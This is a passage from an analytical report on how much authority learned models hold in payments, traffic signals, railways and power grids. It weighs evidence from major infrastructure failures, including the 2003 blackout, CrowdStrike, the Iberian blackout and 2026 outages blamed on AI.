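In August 2020, Visa announced an alternative that uses a neural network, and it launched the system in October (Visa, 2020). Hundreds of clients have signed up. The network learns from each bank's past decisions and imitates them during an outage. Most declines have causes other than fraud, such as too little money in the account, so this is not a fraud model. Unlike the fraud scores, the network approves or declines payments itself, which makes it a closed loop.

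Visa reports that the model matches issuers' decisions more than 95% of the time. But if issuers approve 93% of payments, a program that approved everything would match them about 93% of the time. A more useful measure would be the share of payments the bank would have declined that the model also declines. During one European bank's outage, the model raised the approval rate by more than 30% for online and other remote payments and by 20% for in-person payments. This helped customers, but these figures don't show how many of the extra approvals were mistakes that the bank had to pay for.

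### Mass declines and their causes

Three documented episodes show good payments failing in large numbers:

| Date | Where | Extent | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January 2019 | A large Latin American bank | 200,000 declines in three hours; 49% approved | Outage, then fixed stand-in rules |
| 15 February 2019 | A Canadian payment processor | All 600,000 payments over eight hours | Outage, then fixed stand-in rules |
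| 15 August 2026 | Mastercard payments in Australia | Number not disclosed | Faulty system update |

Visa used the two 2019 cases to argue for its learned stand-in, which did not yet exist. In both cases, conventional software declined good payments because the fallback was too strict. In the 2026 case, Commonwealth Bank of Australia blamed a global Mastercard problem, according to The Straits Times' *Mastercard payments being declined in Australia, bank says* (2026). The bank's cash machines kept working. TechSpot's *A botched Mastercard update left Australian shoppers unable to pay* (2026) attributes the failure to an update, which is not in itself evidence that a learned model was involved.

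A faulty fraud model could be harder to notice than any of these. If it wrongly declined 0.6% of good payments instead of 0.5%, that would be about 1,000 more per million, which staff might mistake for normal variation. If it missed more fraud, the company would find out from chargebacks weeks or months later. A company that keeps the previous model running, as Ant did during its test, can switch back quickly, but only after someone notices the problem.

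The number of payments a faulty score could stop depends on how many issuers rely on it. Visa handles about 820 million payments a day, so a fault that made issuers wrongly decline another 0.5% of them would stop about four million a day. The real number would probably be lower, because issuers use different thresholds and often have their own models. But Visa now offers its score for cards on other networks, as does Mastercard, according to Mastercard's *Decision Intelligence*. If a bank uses the same model for both networks, a customer whose Visa card is wrongly declined could try a Mastercard and have it declined for the same reason.

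## Traffic signals and railways

Traffic signals, like card payments, need more decisions than people could approve one by one. In a network of 50 junctions, the British system SCOOT decides about 6,000 times an hour whether to change a light early, on time or late (Hunt, Robertson and colleagues, *SCOOT*, 1981). Cities began handing these decisions to computers in the 1970s, without machine learning. Railways automated the driving of some trains even earlier. On roads and railways, separate fixed logic prevents conflicting movements, whatever the optimising software requests.

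### One SCOOT cycle

Older signals follow fixed plans that engineers calculate for typical traffic at each time of day. As traffic changes, these plans lose about 3% of their effectiveness a year, according to the UK transport department's leaflet *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (DETR, 1999). SCOOT's developers tested it in Glasgow in the late 1970s, and Maidstone installed the first commercial system in 1980, according to the University of Leeds' *SCOOT, UK*.

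Detectors, usually wire loops under the road, register vehicles as they enter a street. A computer estimates when those vehicles will reach the next stop line and how long the queue there will be. It then tests small changes to the split (how the junction divides green time), the offset (when its green starts relative to other junctions) and the cycle (how long the full sequence takes).

Suppose a main road and a side road meet at a junction with an 80-second signal cycle. Changeovers take up 10 seconds of each cycle, and one vehicle can leave each road for every two seconds of green. Saturation is the number of vehicles that arrive divided by the number that can leave during the green.

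| Road | Arrivals per cycle | Green before | Saturation before | Green after | Saturation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 20 | 42 s | 95% | 46 s | 87% |
| Side | 9 | 28 s | 64% | 24 s | 75% |

SCOOT chooses the option that makes the highest saturation as low as possible, so it gives the main road four more seconds. DETR describes steps of one to four seconds. Only part of each change carries over into the stored timings, so one random surge does not distort later cycles.

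SCOOT next adjusts the offset, the time between one junction turning green and the following junction turning green. Once per cycle, it compares the current offset with one four seconds shorter and one four seconds longer. If the following junction is 40 seconds' drive away but turns green 48 seconds after the first, the leading cars wait eight seconds. SCOOT can remove this wait in two cycles, unless the change would cause longer queues on other nearby streets.

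SCOOT reviews the cycle length every five minutes, or more often when traffic is building up, to keep the busiest junction in each area about 90% saturated. If traffic grows until even the best split leaves both roads at 91%, SCOOT can lengthen the cycle from 80 seconds to 96. Changeovers still take 10 seconds per cycle, so they use a smaller share of the time, and saturation falls to about 89%.

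### How SCATS measures the same traffic

SCATS, which the government of New South Wales in Australia introduced in 1975, places its main detectors at the stop line and measures the gaps between vehicles. McCann, in *A Review of SCATS Operation and Deployment in Dublin*, gives its formula:

saturation = (green time − (total gap time − vehicles × ideal gap)) / green time

The ideal gap is the average gap when the lane carries its highest recorded flow. If the ideal gap is 0.9 seconds, 16 vehicles need 14.4 seconds of gaps. If their gaps total 22.4 seconds during a 40-second green, 8 seconds go unused, so saturation is 32/40, or 80%.

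At one group of junctions in Dublin, engineers had set the signal cycle to 100 seconds at 88% saturation and 120 seconds at 96%. Interpolating between these settings gave 105 seconds for a reading of 90%. The traffic control system, SCATS, then adjusted for demand in earlier cycles and set the cycle to 112 seconds, two seconds shorter than the previous one.

SCATS updates the highest recorded flow automatically, so this part of its behaviour comes from data. But engineers wrote the formula and the rules that use the result, which makes SCATS a self-calibrating classical controller. SCOOT also updates its estimate of traffic continually, but it does not learn new ways to respond.

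Both systems change the lights within limits without approval. Dublin usually allows cycles of 40 to 120 seconds. The controller beside the road enforces safety timings, such as the time pedestrians need to finish crossing. If it loses contact with the central computer, it runs the junction by itself or follows a stored plan.

SCOOT is in use in more than 350 towns and cities, according to TRL Software's *SCOOT®*, a page from its developer. Transport for NSW's *Who We Are* reports that more than 65,000 junctions in 218 cities have SCATS. Such systems are less common in the US, where only 4–5% of signals are adaptive, according to a traffic engineer quoted in Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*

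### How much adaptive signals help

Hunt and colleagues measured journeys through 62 signals in Glasgow and Coventry and found that SCOOT reduced delay by an average of about 12% compared with up-to-date fixed plans. The developers ran these surveys themselves, but later results are similar. A 1993 project in Toronto found 14% less delay than under the city's existing plans, and 61% less after a baseball game. ITS International reports a reduction of 12.84% across 600 London junctions, based on modelling that was later validated.

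How much SCOOT reduces delay depends heavily on the age of the plan it replaces. DETR estimates that SCOOT cuts delay by 12% compared with a new plan and by 20% compared with a typical one. If delay is 100 hours under a new plan, it is therefore 88 hours under SCOOT and 110 under the typical plan. Delay grows by 3% a year as a plan ages, so the typical plan is about three years out of date. A city with a typical plan would save 22 hours by installing SCOOT. It would save 10 by only updating the plan, and would have to keep updating it. Toronto estimated that an update would take 30 person-years of work.

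The Federal Highway Administration's *Measures of Effectiveness and Validation Guidance for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies* reports US field tests in which average travel times from test drives, the traditional measure, showed no clear difference between adaptive control and ordinary coordinated signals. By contrast, Transport for NSW's *Move Smarter* advertises 28% shorter travel times with SCATS but gives no baseline beside the figure, so the claim is grade 1 evidence.

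### Surtrac plans each junction separately

Surtrac, from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, sets signal timings with a computer at each junction instead of a central one. Each computer groups approaching vehicles into clusters and calculates the order for letting them through that causes the least total delay (Smith, Barlow and colleagues, 2013, *SURTRAC*). It can revise this schedule every second.

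Suppose three cars are waiting on a side road that has a green light and need six seconds to clear. Ten cars on the main road will arrive in five seconds and need 20 seconds to pass, and each changeover takes five seconds. If the side road goes first, the ten cars each wait six seconds, a total of 60 vehicle-seconds. If the main road goes first, the three cars each wait 30 seconds, a total of 90. Surtrac would let the side road go first and send the ten cars' expected arrival time to the next junction, which includes them in its own schedule.

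Surtrac's scheduler uses dynamic programming, which is also used to compute ACAS X's tables, and contains no learned model. The news site Route Fifty still calls Surtrac "artificially intelligent" in *Signals Along 'Smart Spines' Optimize Traffic Flow* (2022). Surtrac controls the lights without a person approving its decisions, but the original signal controller enforces minimum and maximum green times.

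In a 2012 pilot at nine junctions, Surtrac cut travel times by 26% and waiting times by 41%. Smith and colleagues compared about a dozen test runs before the switch to Surtrac with about a dozen after it, three months apart. Traffic was about 5% heavier in the second set, which should have made improvement harder. However, four of the 12 test routes got worse on at least one measure in each rush hour. One junction had also previously used a single uncoordinated timing plan, which is easy to improve on.

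Evaluators later compared traffic with Surtrac on and off along a corridor of 23 Pittsburgh junctions. The university's researchers helped collect the data. With Surtrac on, vehicles stopped less often. On one of the two main streets, westbound speeds rose in the morning and afternoon peaks but fell at midday.

Gains for drivers can also disadvantage other road users. Carnegie Mellon University reports that pedestrians and cyclists noticed longer waits because Surtrac's cameras mainly detected vehicles. By then Surtrac ran 50 junctions, and Route Fifty reported in 2022 that Pittsburgh planned to expand it to nearly 150.

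### Green Light advises engineers

Google's Green Light uses machine learning. It infers when each signal changes from the anonymised movements of phones running Google Maps, then looks for better timings. A typical suggestion moves five seconds of green time from one direction to another. City engineers decide whether to make the change, and Google's software then measures the effect.

Boston provides the most detailed results. In the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*, the city's former chief of streets, Jascha Franklin-Hodge, writes that Boston has applied suggestions at more than a quarter of its 900 signals since 2024. Delay fell by an average of 13% at the modified junctions, but engineers reversed the changes at about a third of locations because they brought no improvement or made traffic worse. If the 13% covers only the changes Boston kept, and the reversed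 changes are counted as no reduction, the average reduction across all the changes is about 9%.

The reversals are useful evidence of who has authority in practice, and few operators publish such evidence. The City of Boston also confirms that its engineers assessed each suggestion for safety and feasibility. This is grade 3 evidence that Green Light is advisory. The evidence of its benefits is weaker, because the software that suggested the changes also measured their effects.

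Engineers have good reasons to reject Green Light's suggestions. Franklin-Hodge notes that it sometimes infers the wrong signal sequence at complex junctions, and that it doesn't analyse whole corridors. Some apparent opportunities to improve timings came from broken detectors, and repairing those mattered more than changing the timings. A longer signal cycle near a station might help cars but make a larger number of pedestrians wait. Scientific American reports that engineers in Manchester often ignored the suggestions because they had set the lights to favour buses or keep commuters out of residential streets.

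Google's *Project Green Light's work to reduce urban emissions using AI* reports a "potential" reduction in stops of up to 30%. Google's reported results come from 70 junctions, most of them without adaptive control, so they do not show how Green Light compares with SCOOT or SCATS.

### Learned controllers that act alone

A trial in Manchester is an exception to the pattern these four systems suggest, in which older software acts alone and newer, learned software advises. *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, an account by the supplier Vivacity Labs in Highways News, describes a reinforcement-learning agent that practised on simulated traffic and then controlled five real junctions together. By September 2021, another junction was running under learned control from 07:00 to 19:00 without constant human monitoring. Vivacity reported journey times about 30% shorter on key routes,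 which is grade 1 evidence. It is unclear from the account whether the junctions stayed under learned control after the trial.

Newer versions of the old systems may also combine learning with automatic action. TRL Software sells SCOOT 8 AI, which it says forecasts traffic up to 30 minutes ahead and adjusts the lights automatically. The company claims journey times up to 15% shorter than with current systems but cites no trial. If a trained model makes the forecasts and the existing optimiser uses them, this is a case of automatic input.

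FUSION, which the supplier Yunex Traffic developed with Transport for London (TfL), is harder to classify. TfL announced in 2024 that FUSION could replace London's SCOOT system. Tees Valley Combined Authority's *New technology to slash delays and boost bus reliability* (2025) calls it "AI-powered" and reports that it was adjusting signals at 40% of eligible sites in Tees Valley, in north-east England. But Highways News describes its modelling and forecasting as building on SCOOT's approach, and these do not necessarily use a learned model.

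| System | Learned part | Who changes the lights? |
|---|---|---|
| SCOOT, original version | None | Software |
| SCATS | None, apart from self-calibration | Software |
| Surtrac | None in the scheduler | Software |
| Green Light | Signal model and suggestions | City engineers |
| Vivacity's 2021 trial | Choice of signal changes | Software |

Green Light is advisory partly because that makes it faster to adopt. It does not connect to the signal system, so Boston could start using it within weeks. Franklin-Hodge estimates that full integration would have taken months or years. Headlines can make advisory software sound like AI control. Smart Cities Dive's *North Carolina installs 2,500 AI-based traffic signals* (2025) is about software that, according to its supplier, helps engineers improve how the signals operate.

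### What keeps trains apart

Railways separate safety from efficiency even more strictly. A train cannot steer around another, and at 160 kilometres an hour it may need about 1.4 kilometres to stop. Signalling therefore has to reserve a clear path well ahead of each train.

An interlocking is the system that keeps trains off conflicting paths. Before it lets a signal show green, it checks that the track ahead is empty, that the points (the movable rails at a junction) are locked in position, and that no other train has a path that crosses this one. If any check fails, the signal stays red, even if a dispatcher or a computer has requested the route. Early interlockings used metal bars to block unsafe combinations of levers. Modern ones use relays or software, but the rules remain explicit, so engineers can verify them by testing or mathematical proof.

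Automatic train protection guards against a driver missing a signal. An onboard computer tracks the train's speed and continually calculates whether the train can still stop within the distance it is allowed to travel. At 160 kilometres an hour, with braking of 0.7 metres per second squared and a two-second delay, the train needs 1,500 metres to stop. If the driver has not started braking when that distance remains, the computer applies the brakes. The equation and safety margins are fixed, and the calculation does not need a learned model.

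These protections made driverless trains possible long before modern AI. The industry describes automation in four main grades:

| Grade | Who drives? | Who handles doors and emergencies? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driver, with train protection | Driver | Many main-line trains |
| 2 | Software | Driver in the cab | London's Victoria line, since 1968 |
| 3 | Software | Attendant on board | London's Docklands Light Railway |
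| 4 | Software | Software, with remote staff | Paris Métro line 14, since 1998 |

A higher grade of automation does not imply more machine learning. Line 14 runs without staff on board, and its developers mathematically proved that the safety-critical software matched its specification. Deutsche Bahn, Germany's national railway, introduced automatic driving on part of Hamburg's S-Bahn, or suburban railway, in 2021. Drivers stayed in the cab, so this was only grade 2. Conventional software controls speed and braking in both cases.

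### Learned forecasts and advice for dispatchers

Learned models can help more with delays. When two trains need the same track, dispatchers decide which goes first, and a good choice depends on knowing when each will arrive.

Suppose a regional train is ready to enter a shared line at 10:00 and takes 12 minutes to cross it. A late express is due at the line at 10:03 and takes eight minutes, and trains must stay two minutes apart. If the regional train goes first, the express is delayed by three minutes. If the dispatcher holds the regional train until 10:05, the regional train is delayed by five. With 400 passengers on the express and 150 on the regional train, holding the regional train causes 750 passenger-minutes of delay instead of 1,200.

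If the express arrives at 10:07 instead, the better choice is to let the regional train go first, which delays no one, because holding it until 10:09 adds 1,350 passenger-minutes of delay. A machine-learning forecast that predicts the later arrival is valuable even if a person or a conventional program makes the decision. A wrong forecast can cause a delay but not a collision, because the interlocking still allows only one train onto each section of track.

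Deutsche Bahn has given its Stuttgart S-Bahn dispatchers software that it describes as AI. The software predicts how a disruption will spread and proposes changes, and the dispatchers decide whether to adopt them. Experienced dispatchers also recover lost time without it, so measuring its benefit would require comparing similar disruptions with and without the software.

Swiss Federal Railways uses a traffic management system that predicts conflicts and can send drivers a recommended speed, so that a train slows gently instead of stopping at a red signal. This too can work with conventional calculations. The Swiss railway also helped create Flatland, a simulated rail network for testing dispatching methods, and the German and French railways later joined the project. A program based on search and optimisation won the 2020 Flatland competition, ahead of the reinforcement-learning entries.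 The simulated network is simplified, but the result suggests that conventional planning is a strong baseline for train dispatching, as it is in wastewater treatment. The AI4REALNET project also works on dispatching.

### Finding faults and obstacles

Fault detection is a safer first use of AI, because a model can add to existing inspections without replacing them. For example, a motor that usually moves a set of points in four seconds may begin to take five, or draw more current. A learned model can compare this with the motor's behaviour in similar weather and alert maintenance staff before the points fail.

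From September 2024 to January 2025, New York's subway tested a Google system that used phones mounted on trains to record vibration and sound. The operator reported that the software found 92% of the defect locations that its inspectors had identified. That figure doesn't account for false alarms, so most of the alerts could still have been wrong. The system was advisory, because inspectors still had to check the track.

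Obstacle detection is the clearest case for using machine learning in the train cab. Many driverless metros keep people off the track with tunnels, fences or platform doors, but ordinary railways have level crossings, animals and fallen trees. Deutsche Bahn and the French national railway, SNCF, have both tested trains that use cameras and other sensors to detect obstacles. Some of the French prototypes also had to read trackside signals designed for human drivers. Fixed rules for recognising every obstacle in all weather would be very hard to write, so developers train models on images instead.

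Even a perfect model could not always prevent a collision. If a sensor first detects a person 300 metres ahead, a train braking at 0.7 metres per second squared can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 74 kilometres an hour or less, even with an instant reaction. Emergency braking for a false alarm can also injure standing passengers and delay the trains behind. Developers must therefore show how often the model misses real obstacles and how often it brakes when the track is clear. These rates cannot be proved from a specification in the way that an interlocking's rules can.

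## What part machine learning played in major failures

Engineers can prove that a railway interlocking follows its rules, but they do this for few conventional programs. Faults in conventional programs have contributed to some of the largest infrastructure failures of the past 25 years. Investigators have examined the five failures below in detail and did not report a learned model as a cause of any of them.

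| Failure | Scale | What started it | What spread it automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, August 2003 | About 50 million people | Power lines in Ohio touched trees | Relays disconnected lines and power stations |
| Rogers network, Canada, July 2022 | Over 12 million customers | An error during an upgrade | Routers flooded the network's core with data |
| UK flight planning, August 2023 | Over 700,000 passengers | One unusual flight plan | The backup system failed in the same way |
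| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | About 8.5 million computers | A faulty content file | Computers installed the file without approval |
| Blackout in Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Over 50 million people | A rapid rise in voltage | Generators disconnected, which raised the voltage further |

### The 2003 blackout

The 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada affected about 61,800 megawatts of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). It began when power lines in Ohio heated up, sagged and touched trees. Relays disconnected each line that short-circuited, and its power moved to the remaining lines.

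Operators at FirstEnergy, the local grid company, could have relieved those lines by cutting off some customers. But they did not know that their alarm software had stopped working almost two hours before the cascade. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) traces the failure to a bug in a program of about four million lines. Two parts of the program had tried to change the same data at once, which left the alarm process stuck in a loop. Just after 16:05, a relay on the overloaded Sammis-Star line reacted as if there were a short circuit and disconnected the line. EEPower reports that this closed a major path into northern Ohio and triggered the wider cascade.

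The alarm software was conventional, and no step in this sequence depended on a learned model. Using one would have been possible at the time, since Australia's TransGrid had a neural network for demand forecasts in 1997.

Investigators put most of the blame on FirstEnergy's poor communications, inadequate training and failure to trim trees. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the North American grid reliability organisation NERC, goes further by rejecting "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and instead holding the responsible people and organisations to account. This is a sensible way to prevent another blackout, but it makes such reports harder to use as a record of which software failed.

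### Rogers and the UK flight-planning system

The Rogers outage lasted 26 hours and disrupted Interac, the Canadian payment network. During an upgrade, staff removed a filter that limited how much routing information reached the core routers. The routers had no overload protection of their own, so the excess routing information crashed them. Repairs took longer because engineers reached the routers through a network that depended on the same core.

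The upgrade that led to the July 2022 Rogers outage had seven phases, and Rogers had at first rated it high-risk. After the early phases succeeded, a risk-assessment algorithm lowered the rating for the sixth phase, which caused the outage, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024). The algorithm may not have used machine learning, since a fixed rule that lowers the rating after each success would produce the same result. People also chose to rely on the rating. MobileSyrup's *July 2022 Rogers outage caused by human error, prolonged by management ‘deficiencies’* (2024) reports that the review attributed the outage to human error.

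The UK failure began with a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route included two waypoints with the same three-letter code, one in North Dakota and one in Normandy. When the software searched for the point where the flight would leave UK airspace, it picked the wrong waypoint and could not process the result. It shut down to avoid passing bad data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and shut down too, all within about 20 seconds.

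Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand, which was much slower. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* also examined the recovery. According to Newswav (2024), staff contacted a more senior engineer 34 minutes after the on-site engineer began checks, and the senior engineer had trouble logging in remotely. The program that failed was made of explicit rules, and its designers had not provided for that combination of waypoints. People often have a similar worry about learned models, which may behave unpredictably in situations their training did not cover.

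### CrowdStrike's content file

The CrowdStrike outage is the easiest of the five to mistake for an AI failure, because the company's security software, Falcon, does use machine learning. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the learned models come with full releases of the sensor, the part of Falcon that runs on each computer, and that customers can delay these releases. The faulty file was Rapid Response Content, a different category that CrowdStrike sends out between releases to look for new kinds of attack. According to SC Media UK, the sensor reads these files with an engine based on regular expressions. A regular expression is an explicit text pattern, such as "begins with these four letters", and involves no machine learning.

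The crash happened because the template for this type of file defined 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20. Earlier files accepted any value in the last field, so the sensor never read it. The file of 19 July 2024 required a particular value there, so the sensor tried to read a twenty-first item from a list of 20, reached memory outside the list, and crashed Windows.

A checking program had passed the file because it also assumed 21 fields. SecurityWeek reports that CrowdStrike had no test that would have caught the mismatch. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many crashed computers needed repair by hand. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to a small group of customers first, the crashes would have exposed the mistake before it reached airlines, banks and hospitals around the world.

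This explanation comes from the company responsible, but the evidence for it is strong because outside engineers could examine the file and the crash records themselves.

### The Iberian blackout

The blackout of 28 April 2025 is the most recent of the five, so a learned model could most plausibly have played a part in it. A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators published its final report in March 2026. *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the European association of transmission operators, attributes the blackout to a combination of factors, most of them related to voltage.

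Grids control voltage partly through reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current system without delivering net energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output. A plant that absorbed 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 megawatts would absorb only 10 when its output fell to 50 megawatts, even if the voltage was already too high.

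Shortly before the blackout, operators had calmed two episodes of oscillation on the grid, partly by reducing exports. This worked, but it also raised the voltage. From 12:32, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts and therefore absorbed less reactive power. Voltage rose until protective equipment began to disconnect generators:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
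| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

Each disconnection left the grid absorbing less reactive power and pushed the voltage higher. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that some generators disconnected too early because their owners had set the protection below the required limits. Automatic schemes then cut off customers, as designed, but they were meant for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency, and cutting demand can make high voltage worse.

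Spain also had shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, but operators had to connect them by hand. About 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some of the rest during the oscillations, when voltage was low, and had no time to reconnect it because only 22 seconds passed between the transformer's disconnection and the loss of synchronism. The panel recommends automatic control of the reactors, which does not require machine learning. Damián Cortinas, the chair of ENTSO-E's board, said at a press briefing that the problem "isn't about high technology", according to Science Media Centre Spain.

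### Why a learned model could be missing from the record

The clearest documented failures of learned models on electricity grids are poor predictions, such as the repeated errors of AEMO's old neural network and the high-risk days that MISO's risk model missed. The published accounts do not report that customers lost power as a result.

Winter Storm Fern is harder to classify because the published figures do not separate the neural network's errors from those of MISO's other forecasting methods. The network may have contributed to the documented forecast failure, but the figures do not establish that it did. Forecast error was also only one cause of MISO's emergency.

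An official report can be accurate and still omit a learned model's role. For example, a model might underestimate demand, so the dispatch program starts too few power stations, and a generator then fails. Investigators may list "demand exceeded the forecast" and "generator failure" as causes. Unless they ask what produced the forecast, the report won't show whether it came from a neural network, a formula or a person. If they follow NERC's approach, they may blame a manager for poor supervision and never discuss the model.

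In the Iberian case, according to Power Magazine, changes in electricity trading schedules caused fast changes in output. An owner could plan such changes using a price forecast from a machine-learning model, so a model might have influenced a plant's output without any fault in the grid's equipment. There is no evidence that this happened, but checking would require the traders' records as well as the power station's.

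Even the physical record was incomplete. pv magazine reports that several generator owners said they had no fault records for disconnections before the blackout, and the panel could not determine what caused some of them. Another 208 megawatts of smaller wind and solar units reduced output or disconnected for unknown reasons. If investigators can't find out why a plant disconnected, they are unlikely to find out which forecast its owner used that morning.

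Investigators can determine what part a model played in a failure when the records exist. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to establish that its software had detected the person 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified them as a pedestrian. For a grid failure, investigators would need the model's inputs, its output, its version number, and a record of who or what acted on the output. They could then rerun the event in a simulation with a correct forecast, and if the blackout still occurred, they could conclude that the model's error was not decisive.

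Like the investigations they draw on, incident databases can miss the part AI played in a failure. The public AI Incident Database relies largely on news reports, so an outage normally enters it only if somebody has linked the outage to AI. Databases of power cuts can list an outage without identifying the software involved.

Five cases would also be too few to compare learned models with conventional software, even if the record were complete. Suppose learned models ran 2% of the systems in which a fault could cause a failure this large, and were ten times as likely as conventional software to cause one. They would then account for about 17% of such failures, and there would be a 40% chance that none of the five involved a learned model. If learned models were as reliable as conventional software, that chance would be 90%. The five cases are therefore only weak evidence for equal reliability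 over a tenfold difference. The 2% is an assumption, since there is no good count of such systems, and the five cases are not a random sample.

### Outages blamed on AI in November 2026

When the FAA halted departures across the US on 13 November 2026, reporters asked about AI. According to Ryan, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy replied that the SMART planning tool was not connected to STARS or ERAM, the systems that process radar data for controllers. This is a good reason to rule out SMART, but not every other piece of software in the network.

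On 30 November, the FAA's network contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026) reports the company as saying that moving one circuit from copper wire to fibre had made the problem worse and flooded the system with messages. Instability spread to 17 of the FAA's 22 en-route centres. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports that more than 18,000 flights were disrupted over three days. It adds that HPE, a network equipment maker, disputes the blame, so the technical cause may not be settled. L3Harris's account involves neither a learned model nor a security update.

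Banks and Microsoft services also had outages that month, and the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, suggested that AI could be responsible for the whole series. *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Mullin was passing on a suggestion from a technology expert. Mullin described a program that writes code to fix itself and compared the effects to altering a house, where "everything else starts changing". On the evening of the ground stop, he had said that investigators had found no evidence of AI-related interference.

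Mullin is right that a change to one part of a connected system can disrupt the others, but a human engineer's change can do the same, as it did at Rogers. To support the claim about AI, investigators would need to show that an AI system wrote or installed the change that caused a particular outage. A log of who or what wrote, approved and installed each update would be enough to test this.

A second claim has better support but a misleading headline. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that bank executives and officials from the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency, told Congress that rushed security fixes had caused US outages. They said AI models were finding many security flaws, and organisations were hurrying to install fixes before attackers could use them. A congressional official said organisations were installing more fixes at once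 than "the system was designed for". *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the same explanation under a more accurate headline.

If this account is right, AI contributed to some of the outages, because without it there would have been fewer urgent fixes. But the AI was used to find flaws in software, not to operate the bank or network that failed, so a bank with no learned model in its payment system could have had the same outage. The episode is evidence that AI can strain infrastructure it does not control, and that organisations need to test and stagger even urgent fixes. It is not evidence about how reliably learned models control equipment. The explanation became public second-hand, through unnamed sources, and it does not match L3Harris's account of the ground stop.

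CISA and its partners make a more careful claim than either of these, warning that tighter links between AI systems could make failures cascade. The five failures support the idea that a fault can spread before anyone can stop it when systems act on each other's output without a pause. The warning also assumes that adding a learned model makes the links tighter. This is true where the model's output replaces a person's approval, but not where the model replaces a formula that already acted without approval.

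None of this establishes whether learned models fail more often than the software they replace. That would require comparing how often similar systems doing the same job fail over the same period. The study of French wastewater plants comes closest, but it measured ordinary operation at separate plants, and a fault that spread to hundreds of them at once might be too rare to appear in three and a half years of data.

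## What the cases share and where they differ

The cases show how much authority operators give to learned models and for which tasks, but nobody has published comparable failure rates for learned and conventional control. The table lists 20 systems that operators have used on live infrastructure and that contain, or probably contain, a learned model. Some of the times to act in the table are estimates based on the task.

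| System | Learned part | Level | What acts on the output | Time to act | Fallback | Grade | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery-charge forecast, ERCOT | Seven averaged models | Advisory | Control room staff | Minutes to hours | None described | 3 | 2025 |
| Outage-request checks, California ISO | Language model | Advisory | Outage staff | Overnight | Manual review | 2 | 2025 |
| Pump advice, Enbridge | Type not given | Advisory | Pipeline controllers | Minutes | None described | 2 | Undated |
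| Traffic forecast, Maastricht | Neural network | Advisory | Supervisors | Hours | None described | 2 | Undated |
| SMART, FAA | Not specified | Advisory | Facility managers | Hours | None described | 2 | 2026 |
| Green Light, Boston | Signal model, suggestions | Advisory | City engineers | Days | Previous timings | 3 | Since 2024 |
| Dispatching advice, Stuttgart S-Bahn | Not specified | Advisory | Dispatchers | Minutes | Dispatchers' own plans | 2 | Undated |
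| Track inspection, New York subway | Sound and vibration model | Advisory | Inspectors | Days | Ordinary inspections | 2 | 2024–25 |
| Reserve requirement, MISO | Risk model | Between advisory and automatic input | Optimisation program | Hours | Staff decision | 3 | 2026 |
| Demand forecast, AEMO | Neural network | Automatic input | Dispatch program | 5 minutes | Staff adjustment | 4 | 2016 |
| Demand forecast, PJM | Neural networks | Automatic input | Dispatch program | 5 minutes | Staff adjustment | 3 | 2023 |
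| Fraud score, Ant International | Model with 7 billion weights | Automatic input | Rules program | 250 milliseconds | Older models | 3 | 2026 |
| Fraud score, Visa | Risk model | Automatic input | Issuer's rules | Under a second | Issuer's other checks | 2 | 2025 |
| Reserve activation, Swissgrid | Probably the forecast | Automatic input or bounded closed loop | Activation software | Minutes | Operators | 2 | Since 2025 |
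| Aeration, French plants | Neural networks, regression | Bounded closed loop | Plant automation | Minutes | Fixed thresholds | 4 | 2022–25 |
| Radio interference, NBN Co | Service prediction, AI agent | Probably bounded closed loop | Network software | Not published | Automatic rollback | 2 | 2026 |
| RAN Guardian, Deutsche Telekom | Language-model agents | Bounded closed loop | The agent | Minutes | None described | 2 | Since 2025 |
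| Payment routing, Razorpay | Decision trees | Close to bounded closed loop | Routing software | Seconds | None described | 2 | 2021 |
| Stand-in approvals, Visa | Neural network | Closed loop, limits unclear | Visa's network | Seconds | None described | 2 | Since 2020 |
| Signal control, Manchester | Reinforcement-learning agent | Closed loop, limits unclear | The agent | Seconds | None described | 1 | 2021 |

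Eight of the 20 systems are advisory, four provide automatic input, and four are bounded closed loops or nearly so. MISO's reserve model and Swissgrid's software each fall between two levels. The remaining two, Visa's stand-in model and the Manchester agent, act alone. Too little is public about their limits to rule out a full closed loop.

These counts describe selected cases and do not give a rate for any sector. Adding the demand forecasts of MISO and ERCOT, for example, would raise the count for automatic input from four to six. Each row counts once, whether the model scores hundreds of millions of payments a day or makes three or four changes to a mobile network. Operators probably publicise their successes more readily than the tools they abandoned. Only two of the 20 cases have grade 4 evidence.

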